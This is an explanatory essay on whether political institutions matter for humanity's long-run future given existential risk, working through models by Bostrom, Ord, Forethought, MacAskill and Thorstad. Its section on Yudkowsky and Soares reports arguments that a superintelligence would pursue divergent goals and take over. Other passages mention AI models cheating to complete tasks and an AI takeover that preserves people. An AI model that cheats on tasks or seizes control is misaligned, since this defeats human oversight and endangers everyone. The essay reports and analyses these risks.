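# Do political institutions matter for the long-run future if existential risk from technology dominates?

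## What would it mean for political institutions not to matter?

Political institutions are the lasting rules and bodies through which people make and enforce collective decisions, within states (constitutions, courts, parliaments, ministries) and between them (treaties, alliances, international agencies). People usually judge these institutions by what they do for those who live under them. More recently, some moral philosophers have judged present choices by their effect on humanity's whole future, which could last millions of generations. These philosophers worry most about catastrophes that would cut that future off, and they expect the worst of these to come from technology, particularly nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence.

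If a single engineered pandemic could end humanity's future, the difference between a good constitution and a mediocre one may seem minor. One reply is that governments build, license and ban the dangerous technologies, so the quality of government may decide whether the catastrophe happens. Another is that survival under a dreadful government might be worth little. The dispute is only about the long run, since a government that tortures its citizens matters to them whatever happens in a million years.

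### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat that, if it happened, would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined existential risks more briefly as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On both definitions, an existential catastrophe is essentially human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Writers use "existential risk" both for the probability of such a catastrophe and for anything that could cause one.

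Ord put the existential risk for this century at around one in six, against roughly one in a hundred for the twentieth. He offers these figures as judgements, because the risks are too complex for simple mathematical analysis and, being unprecedented, have no track record from which to estimate a frequency. His figure for this century falls within the 10–20% range that Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called fairly typical among people who work on the subject. Bostrom added that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement.

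Both definitions include political outcomes as well as extinction. Bostrom's 2002 list includes a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt and then permanently stops technological progress, and a repressive global regime that achieves only a very small part of the good it could. He excludes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, which he thought would be extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, he further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them.

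A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so some political risks are themselves existential risks. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk includes such political disasters as well as plagues and wars. Anyone who ranks existential risk above politics therefore has to specify which parts of politics they mean.

### Regimes, capacity and the order between states

The word "institutions" covers three things that can vary independently, and arguments about one often get passed off as arguments about another.

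Regime type is how a country chooses and constrains its rulers, on a range from liberal democracy to autocracy. It could affect how well a country prepares for engineered pandemics. Preparation costs money now and may show no benefit for decades, and Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that politicians who want re-election favour policies with visible short-term benefits. This is a reason to doubt democracy but not to prefer its rivals, since the two philosophers think most existing non-democracies would also have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier Covid-19. Regime type is also a coarse category. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems in surveillance and policing, distinguishes authoritarianism as a classification of regimes from authoritarian practices, which technology can support under any regime.

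State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whatever its regime type. In October 1962 the Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba, more than 90 of them tactical weapons for use against an American invasion fleet. Khrushchev had given the local commander the codes for the tactical weapons and the authority to fire them. He then withdrew that authority, but Ord recounts that Khrushchev came to fear his officers would disobey, because a Soviet general had just shot down an American U-2 spy plane against his explicit orders. Khrushchev led a highly centralised autocracy and wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but he could not be sure that his own army would let him. Capacity can also decline unnoticed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control disappointed him during Covid, and he passes on the hypothesis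 that their skills had atrophied over decades without a test.

The order between states consists of the treaties, alliances and international bodies that restrain how governments deal with one another. Two well-run governments can still drive each other into an arms race if neither can trust the other to stop. Foresight alone does not prevent this. Bostrom points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. A reform that makes every country more democratic might not reduce this problem.

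### A formula for the value of the future

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research group Forethought, separates the probability of survival from the quality of the future given survival. It assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Since the future's value without survival is about zero, its expected value (the average over possible futures, weighted by probability) is roughly the probability of surviving this century times the expected value given survival.

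Survival this century does not guarantee survival afterwards, and the full expression therefore has a further factor, the probability of lasting through later centuries given that humanity gets through this one. Forethought assumes that present actions cannot change this factor, treats it as a constant and divides it out. What remains is

EV ≈ S × F

where S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, as a share of the best feasible future. If some policy changes both quantities a little, the change in value is about

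F × (change in S) + S × (change in F)

because the leftover product of two small changes is negligible. The weights cross over. A better chance of survival is worth more when the future it protects is good, and a better future is worth more when it is likely to arrive. With S at 80% and F at 10%, figures Forethought uses for illustration, one percentage point of F is worth eight of S.

Dividing out the constant, as Forethought does, is harder to justify when assessing institutions. The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so a long future depends on the rate falling. A durable institution that lowered the hazard rate in the twenty-third century would add value that S × F leaves out.

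The boundary between S and F also depends on how survival is defined. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Greaves (2023), surveying possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, instead measures the loss against the value expected before the event, and would accept either 90% or 50% as the fraction that makes a catastrophe existential. Under Forethought's definition, a permanent world dictatorship that achieves 0.5% of the value of the best feasible future counts as survival with a very low F. Under Greaves's, if the expected value beforehand was 8% of the best feasible (80% times 10%), the dictatorship has destroyed more than nine-tenths of it and is an existential catastrophe. The dictatorship is equally bad in both cases, but a person who cares only about S will fight it under one definition and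 ignore it under the other. This is a good reason to distrust any argument for neglecting politics that depends on where the boundary is set.

### Three claims, and how they combine

"Institutions do not matter for the long-run future" can now be taken apart.

The value claim is that institutions have little effect on the value of the long-run future except by changing the chance of catastrophe. In the formula, they barely change F. Someone might believe this because they expect any surviving civilisation to reach a similarly good outcome, whatever government it started with.

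The influence claim is that differences between institutions hardly change the chance of catastrophe, in this century or later. Someone might believe this because they think physics and the pace of discovery determine the outcome. The atomic bomb gives this view some support. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make, and political institutions did not cause that scarcity. Bostrom calls it fortunate, because he thinks civilisation could not have lasted if the bomb had been easy to make, with no defence against it and no way to keep it out of people's hands. Yet he worries that humanity will discover such a technology before it has effective means of global coordination, surveillance or restriction, which are institutions. His example shows that luck in the physics can matter more than government, but not that government makes no difference when the physics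 is less favourable.

The durability claim is that the effects of present institutions fade and so cannot shape the far future. Bostrom comes close to this claim when he writes that people today cannot affect what happens after technological maturity, the point at which humanity's capabilities approach the feasible maximum. But he makes an exception for whether humanity reaches that point and in what condition. This exception is large because that condition could well include who holds power.

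The value claim and the durability claim both make the change in F close to zero. On the value claim, institutions would make little difference to a surviving civilisation even if they lasted; on the durability claim, they do not last. Neither claim affects the change in S, since a treaty that collapses after thirty years may still have prevented a war that would have ended civilisation. The influence claim removes the effect on survival but not the effect on quality.

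So institutions are almost irrelevant only if the influence claim is true and either the value claim or the durability claim is also true. If the influence claim is false, institutions still matter as a means to safety, even to someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. That person would object only to political reforms that don't make survival more likely.

Scepticism about political institutions is more coherent when it combines the influence claim with the durability claim, because existential risk includes permanent tyranny, which is itself a political institution. To hold the influence claim in full, one must believe that differences between institutions hardly change the odds of such a tyranny. If every regime fades, as the durability claim holds, no tyranny is permanent and that part of existential risk disappears. Without the durability claim, the sceptic is in the awkward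 position of granting that a regime could last more or less for ever (through lock-in, in which some feature of civilisation, such as its distribution of power, becomes fixed for a very long time) while denying that today's regimes have much to do with whether one does.

S and F may also have causes in common. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they did so in the badly run world, so the expected F of the future they saved is 1.9% rather than 10%. Forethought uses the example to argue that saving the world is worth less than it seems. The example also implies that whatever makes a world well run would raise both S and F, so an estimate that counts only one of them will be too low. But the numbers are invented, and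 real institutions may raise one at the expense of the other.

### Why nobody can test the claims directly

No existential catastrophe has ever occurred, so nobody can compare institutions that prevented one with institutions that failed to. As Porter and Gibbons note, we cannot wait until afterwards to learn from experience which political systems coped best. Comparing countries does not solve this problem, since extinction would happen to all of them at once, including the well-governed ones.

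Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bostrom argues that even if life on most Earth-like planets died out before intelligence could evolve, any observers would still find themselves on one of the exceptions. And if the catastrophe were political, people might live through it without knowing. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only its inner core knows it is permanent, and everyone else still rationally hopes it will fall.

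Every study therefore measures a substitute and assumes it is linked to the outcome of interest. Porter and Gibbons assess how far a political system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general, and concede that such an indirect method can hardly be definitive. Historians can study near misses, but estimates of the risk vary widely even for the Cuban crisis, one of the best-documented weeks of the Cold War. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, his adviser Paul Nitze at 10%, and Ord, with the benefit of later revelations, at between 10 and 50%. These estimates cover only the chance of war. There are no past cases from which to estimate how likely a nuclear war would be to end civilisation, and Ord warns against treating the two as the same.

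Smaller disasters are another substitute, and here the assumed link has been informally tested at least once. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would unite humanity and push its quarrels into the background. Covid-19 was such a danger, though far from an existential one. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he reports that the unity lasted a few months before the response polarised along the old national and political lines.

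## Why might avoiding catastrophe outweigh the quality of government?

### Bostrom's argument

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people the reachable universe could support if humanity settled it, and so how many potential lives are lost with each year of slower technological progress. Although the numbers are enormous, he concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

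A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom argued that many theories of value give even small reductions in existential risk an enormous expected value. The case does not depend on settling space. If humanity stays on Earth and remains biological, he still expects a catastrophe to cost more than 10 million billion lives, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. (David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like these are inflated.)

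In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. A good life counts for as much whenever someone lives it, and it is better if more good lives exist.
2. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future could contain vastly more good lives than the past has.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy almost all of that value.
4. People alive now can change the probability of an existential catastrophe.
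5. Nothing else they can do would change the expected value of the long-run future by a comparable amount.
6. So anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is Maxipok, which Bostrom offered as a rule of thumb. Some people reject premise 1 because they think morality concerns only those who exist or will exist anyway. For political institutions, the fifth premise matters most, because the first four are compatible with a good constitution being worth as much as a safe laboratory. Even with the fifth, Maxipok gives a reason to ignore only those political improvements that do not change the chance of catastrophe.

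### The price of one percentage point

Whether premise 5 is plausible depends heavily on F, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose S, the probability of survival, is 80%. The table compares raising S by one percentage point with a governance reform that raises F by half a percentage point. It shows the gain from each, in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future, when F is close to its ceiling and when F is low. The last two rows show the most anyone could gain by working on S alone or on F alone.

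| Change | Gain if F = 95% | Gain if F = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| S rises by one point | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| F rises by half a point | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| S rises to 100% | 19 | 2 |
| F rises to 100% | 4 | 72 |

The reform is worth the same in both columns, but the value of survival falls by almost nine-tenths when F drops from 95% to 10%, because the future it protects is so much worse. To match a one-point gain in survival, a reform would have to raise F by about 1.2 points when F is 95%, but by only an eighth of a point when F is 10%. The reform is probably also harder to achieve when F is 95%, since half a point is then a tenth of all the improvement left to make.

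The right-hand column uses figures that the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls close to his own views. They make the loss from poor outcomes 36 times the loss from not surviving (72 against 2). Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing existential risk entirely, because 80% of 12.5% equals 100% of 10%. With MacAskill's more extreme figures, where S is 95% and F is 5%, the ratio is 361. At the other end of the range that Forethought considers reasonable, S is 65%, F is 50% and the ratio is only 1.9. The ratio is above one whenever F is lower than S, so on the question of scale, the two sides disagree about whether surviving is harder than flourishing.

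MacAskill's low F depends on what he counts as 100%, which is a "best feasible future" at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, and that future people probably won't aim accurately enough to hit it. By this standard, even very good societies can score badly. MacAskill thinks the gap between today's world and a "common-sense utopia", with abundance and without our most glaring flaws, might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best futures.

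This is a problem for political reformers as well as for Bostrom. If MacAskill is right, a reform that gave everyone permanent peace, freedom and plenty might hardly raise F. A low F shows that there is a lot of room for improvement, but not that good government, as most people understand it, would achieve much of that improvement.

### Are most futures near-worthless or near-best?

Bostrom saw that his argument depended on how the value of possible futures is distributed. He wrote that existential risk is most useful as a concept if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously in between. MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, call the first possibility Dichotomy. Under their strict definition, the value of possible futures forms two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability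 between them, and nothing anyone does can move an outcome outside the clusters. If people can shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, and if differences within each cluster are comparatively small, then premise 5 follows, and any action that does nearly the most good possible must do so mainly by preventing catastrophe.

To show what Maxipok overlooks, MacAskill and Assadi use an exact version of the formula for small changes in S and F. Let P and K be the same two quantities without the restriction to this century. If an action changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, its total effect is

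(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from a changed chance of catastrophe, and the second is the gain from a better or worse future without one. The two terms have opposite signs in the main example, where terrorists could soon use engineered pathogens to kill everyone and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. Such a government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. The first term is then 0.01 × K₀ and the second is −0.05 × K₀, so forming the world government would cause a net loss of 4% of K₀, even though it is the right choice under Maxipok.

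The example works only if the risk that the world government removes is below 5%, the break-even point. If the government removed a risk of one in six, Ord's estimate for all existential risks this century, the first term would be about 0.17 × K₀, and the government would be well worth having despite its drawbacks. The example therefore refutes Maxipok as a universal rule, but someone who thinks the risks are as high as Ord does could accept the example and still agree with Bostrom about most real decisions.

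#### Convergence, ceilings and extremes

Someone might believe Dichotomy because, as Bostrom suggested, many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal track over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures whatever comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would eventually reach 90%.

One economic argument for expecting this is that people's appetite for goods that benefit themselves diminishes as they get richer, while their appetite for doing good may diminish much more slowly. In a future of astronomical wealth, even someone with a faint wish to do good would therefore spend almost everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish appetites may not diminish. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies. People who do spend their fortunes on what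 they think is good may also be wrong about it, and might, for example, build endless temples to their god. And an immortal dictator with power over everyone could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid the arguments that might change his mind.

Dichotomy would also hold if value had a low ceiling, so that almost any decent civilisation came close to it. This fits common sense rather well. If a restored Earth were home to a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people at any time, few would exchange that future for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But the ceiling must be low enough for ordinary good futures to come close to it, and high enough that the present world does not, or the future would have little to add. MacAskill and Assadi also note that a ceiling on goodness does not imply a floor under badness, since a hell ten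 times as large seems about ten times as bad. With roughly ten billion trillion star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of a universe-wide hell could then make human survival worse than extinction in expectation, which would undermine the case for Maxipok.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that does not devote itself to the best use achieves almost none of the value it could have. The evidence for such a large gap is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Research on perception gives some evidence against the claim, because sensations of light,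 sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right because a survey of human pleasures could reveal little about the best use of a galaxy.

These defences have different implications for government. If civilisations converge, or if value has a low ceiling, almost any surviving society does about as well as any other, and the value claim is true. But if only the best use of resources is worth much, a society with mediocre institutions that never finds that use achieves almost none of the possible value, and its failure counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone following Maxipok could then spend a whole career on constitutions.

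#### Shared universes and uncertain philosophers

MacAskill and Assadi have two further objections that apply however Dichotomy is defended. One is that different groups may divide up the universe. If some of them use their share extremely well and others waste theirs, the value of the whole could be anywhere between near-worthless and near-best, even if each share is one or the other. Moving one per cent of all resources from the wasteful groups to the others would raise the value of the future by about one percentage point. The groups' power when they settle space might determine their shares, and institutions affect who has power.

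A small change in who gets what could have a large effect if there are only two or three groups. But if there are millions of independent groups, good and bad uses of their shares might average out to much the same total whatever anyone did beforehand. Survival until the division would then again matter most, as Bostrom's argument implies.

The other objection is based on uncertainty. Nobody knows whether civilisations converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best uses of resources are. Someone who gives some credence to both a two-cluster picture and a continuous one should average the two, which leaves plenty of probability in the middle. A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the best outcomes may be so much better if Dichotomy is true that this possibility dominates the expected value even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would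 favour still more extreme theories, each with higher stakes and not much less probable than the last, until the expected value was no longer finite.

Uncertainty undermines Dichotomy as a description of the future, but it can also strengthen the case for putting survival first. In the table's example, a person might give a 50% chance to convergence, with F at 95%, and a 50% chance to F being 10%. Her overall F is then 52.5%, so one point of survival is worth about 0.53. If the governance reform works only where civilisations do not converge, it is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.20, so survival is the better choice. The two options are equally valuable when she gives convergence a probability of 24%.

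An overall F of 10%, by contrast, requires giving convergence on near-best futures at most around a 10% chance. That is a confident view about how civilisations nobody has seen would develop morally. It may be correct, but it accounts for much of the 36-to-1 ratio, and readers who are less sure of it would get a much smaller ratio.

#### A weaker premise

A defender of Maxipok can also rely on a weaker claim than Dichotomy. A rule of thumb can be worth following despite some counterexamples if people do better with it than with another rule. Maxipok may meet that standard if most of the lock-ins that would predictably keep a civilisation from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. A universe split evenly between good and wasteful civilisations would be an exception, but such exceptions might be rare. Maxipok also has a practical advantage,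 because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are unlikely to agree on which values or decision-making procedures should last for ever.

This weaker premise is easier to believe than Dichotomy, but it gives no reason to put government second. If it is true, most bad lock-ins are existential catastrophes, and MacAskill and Assadi's list of things that could be locked in includes the first global governing body, the legal status of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space. They add that whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic could also have a lasting effect. Someone who accepts the premise would therefore have to treat a good part of politics as a matter of existential risk. They could still neglect the many reforms that make life somewhat better without affecting anything permanent.

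### Institutions are only part of what makes a future good

Even if F is low and people can raise it, the 72 points in the table are not all attributable to political institutions. MacAskill and Assadi discuss values, institutions and the distribution of power together. In their example of a stable global dictatorship, the value of society could range from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. Reaching the best outcome might require him to change the form of government, but that choice would also depend on his values. A democracy whose citizens all have mistaken values might pursue them very efficiently. To credit institutions with a share of F, we need to show that some are better than others at finding and correcting moral mistakes, or at keeping power away from people who would not try to do so.

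MacAskill thinks some institutional work is promising, such as preventing a small group from seizing power and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. He also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well as accept correction. That work is closer to engineering, and developers could pursue it under many kinds of government.

He also calls tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort produces, the strongest argument against his own view and the reason he is not confident that F should take priority over S. Forethought guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on S. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on lamps that kill airborne germs. Progress on space governance or the rights of AI systems usually requires regulation, often international, which people may resist out of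 self-interest. There is also far more hidden demand for survival than for the good use of distant galaxies. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million for a statistical life, Forethought calculates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all.

However, Forethought guesses that F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than S, which would roughly cancel its lower tractability. It also points to AI safety, which seemed almost hopeless a decade ago and now has dozens of organisations. These guesses could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, which is enough to reverse the result. If F were a hundred times less tractable and only ten times more neglected, MacAskill's ratio of 36 would shrink to 3.6. If F were also no more neglected than S, the ratio would fall to 0.36, and survival would come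 first.

People in this debate are mostly trying to decide where to spend the next hour or dollar, and the difficulty of improving F is a reason to spend it on survival. That difficulty isn't evidence that institutions are unimportant. Forethought is pessimistic about tractability partly because much of the work needs new regulation and often the agreement of other governments. Those political obstacles would matter less if institutions had little effect on how the future goes. It is also uncertain whether any such improvement would last, which is why Michelle Hutchinson, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), still hesitates to rank extreme concentration of power alongside extinction.

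### If superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it

One can also conclude that the quality of government is secondary without taking a view about F. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task) built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction.

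Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this leaves the system with goals that match its developers' wishes in training but diverge from them once it has far more options. A superintelligence with such goals would take the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would be capable enough to win any conflict over them. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it. This danger does not depend on who owns the computers, because a liberal democracy and a military dictatorship would use the same methods and the citizens of both would die.

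It helps to write the risk as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence. If catastrophe follows 99.9% of the time with a careless builder and 99% of the time with a careful one, having the careful builder instead lowers the total risk by less than half a percentage point. An effective ban would lower it by almost 50 points. But if the figures are 60% for the careless builder and 20% for the careful one, having the careful builder lowers the risk by 20 points and a ban lowers it by 30. The builder's regime is irrelevant only if catastrophe is, and remains, nearly certain rather than just likely, whoever builds the superintelligence.

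It is unclear whether the probability of extinction is close to one. Hutchinson reports that longtermists now focus less on extinction partly because alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, looks more promising than some of them expected. Models can infer what people want from a brief and vague request, and when their goals diverge from what people intend, those goals are often intelligible, such as cheating to complete a task. This is some evidence against totally alien goals. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who deny that a superintelligence would care about human wishes, not that it would understand them. Models that cheat even though they can infer what their users want are therefore an awkward example for opponents of Yudkowsky and Soares to rely on.

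In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill put the chance that humanity would survive past 2100 after losing control to AI at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so AI systems with even a slight motive to keep some people alive might do so. He concludes that AI safety is mostly about who guides the future, since the AI systems would spread to the stars in any case. But human survival would not restore the importance of the builder's constitution. If the AI systems preserved people much as people preserve giant pandas, but made nothing valuable with the remaining resources, the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe. If they did make something valuable, the builder could matter through the values it had trained into them.

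Yudkowsky and Soares call for a political solution, an international treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence, put large collections of advanced AI chips under international monitoring, and allow force against a data centre that breaks the rules. They suggest that monitoring might start at as few as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. This would need inspectors, governments able to find and close facilities on their own territory, and great powers willing to enforce the rules on one another. On their argument, the decisive institutional question is therefore whether states can stop every regime from building superintelligence, since it no longer matters which regime would build it.

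The treaty's prospects also depend on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence to be. A head of government who was certain that it would kill everyone would have little reason to cheat by building it in secret. One who put the risk at 10% might see enormous benefits in building it first, and fear that a rival saw them too. The treaty would then have to restrain governments that wanted to race, and its chances would depend partly on how well each government could judge technical evidence that its own companies had a financial interest in disputing.

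## Does the case for reducing risk assume that institutions will make the future safe?

A treaty that stopped the development of superintelligence for a hundred years would leave the next century facing the same danger, along with any new ones invented in the meantime. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, because humanity is unlikely to have the very long future he wants to protect unless the hazard rate falls. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) extends earlier models by Ord and Tom Adamczewski to work out how much this matters.

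### The value of one safer century

The simplest model assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the hazard rate is the same in every century, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

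If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus the same prospects as before, v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. So the gain is

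f × r × v/r = f × v

The hazard rate r cancels out because a higher r means more danger to remove now but less future to save, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Halving this century's risk gains 0.5v, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing all of it gains only v.

Cutting risk by one percentage point is worth less when risk is high. A one-point cut gains 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, because the future protected at the lower risk is ten times as long. Half a century of human life is still an enormous amount of value, but it is far less than the figures Bostrom uses to put existential risk above every other cause.

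The assumption that all centuries are equally valuable is easy to challenge, since later ones may have more people and better lives, so Thorstad also lets value grow over time. At a 20% hazard rate, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v if value grows linearly, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. At a 0.2% hazard rate, the first two figures become 50v and 49,950v, so assuming a higher risk reduces the gain by a larger factor when value grows faster.

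A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's 2022 forum post, suggested that value might instead rise steeply and then level off, perhaps at more than a billion times its present level. Thorstad replied that he had not considered this. If the plateau were a billion times v and began after ten centuries, halving this century's risk would gain more than 50 million v, even if the hazard rate stayed at 20%. But civilisation would have to become a billion times more valuable while remaining as easy to destroy as ours. With more modest growth, making this century safer has astronomical value only if risk falls by a large amount and stays low.

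### Making every later century safer

The calculation changes if someone can cut the risk in all centuries at once. The table shows the effect of halving a 20% hazard rate for different lengths of time.

| How long the halving lasts | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No halving | 4v | none |
| This century only | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| Three centuries | 5.4v | 1.4v |
| Ten centuries | 7.3v | 3.3v |
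| For ever | 9v | 5v |

Permanently halving the risk is worth ten times as much as halving it for this century alone. It is worth as much as preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain this century, since preventing it would save this century's v and the 4v still to come. Even cutting the hazard rate permanently by a sixth, from 20% to 16.7%, gains as much as removing this century's risk completely.

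An institutional reform that made every later century safer could easily outweigh averting a single disaster. The reform would not have to be permanent. If existential risk is 10% a century, humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries, so halving the risk for that long provides about two-thirds of the gain from halving it permanently.

It is unclear whether anyone could found such an institution. Thorstad accepts that international bodies might reduce risk for several centuries, but finds it hard to believe that they or their successors would still be doing so in millions of years. He also notes that a 10% cut in every century's risk would gain only five-ninths of v. Pessimism about risk also lowers the estimated value of other long-term political reforms. At a 20% hazard rate, a reform that made every future century 10% better would gain just 0.4v, because there would probably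 be so few centuries to improve.

### Why astronomical value needs a time of perils

Someone who thinks that risk is high now can still hope for a long future if the danger is temporary. On the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level for good if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

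f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V(safe)

where V(safe) is the value of a future that begins at the lower hazard rate. The part before the plus sign is never more than v, so any astronomical gain has to come from the rest. That is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. Applied to a halving of this century's 20% risk, Thorstad's formula gives these gains:

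| Hazard rate after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 8.1v | 1.8v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 0.5v |

The gain from reducing risk is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. After fifty dangerous centuries, humanity would have only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving to reach safety. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving, but if it lasts a year, the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

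Nobody knows whether the risk will fall. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the future is worth about 641v. Without the fall, it is worth about 4v. If the fall has a 10% chance, the future is worth about 68v, and halving this century's risk adds 8.5v. Raising the chance of the fall from 10% to 11.3% would add about as much. Anyone who relies on this argument should therefore also care about whatever might cause the fall, and if that is a political institution, they cannot treat politics as secondary.

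*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, suggests that 5 or 10% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of lasting safety, and would spare longtermists from relying on tiny probabilities. Whether such a chance is enough depends on how safe the later centuries would be. With a 5% chance that risk falls, halving this century's risk gains about 4.5v if the later risk is 0.1% per century, and about 4,000v if it is one in a million. Thorstad has also objected, in a forum comment on such estimates, that assigning a probability to a claim is not an argument for it.

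### What could bring the risk down?

Pessimists usually argue that risk is high because new technology is powerful. Thorstad thinks this is also a reason to expect more danger later, since future technology will be more powerful still. A commenter on his 2022 post replied that the surprising claim is that risk is high now. Humanity's survival suggests that risk used to be low, so a return to low risk is not obviously less likely than a permanent rise. Another commenter answered that permanently high risk would be more likely whether change follows steady trends or is rare and sudden, and doubted the value of the exercise without a careful look at technology. This seems right, because the history of a species without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses is weak evidence of how it will manage them.

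Wealth might reduce risk if richer societies spent more on safety, although Thorstad doubts that they would spend enough. Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad sees little reason to think that a colony on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or a group determined to spread a pathogen. Settlements many light years apart might have time to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

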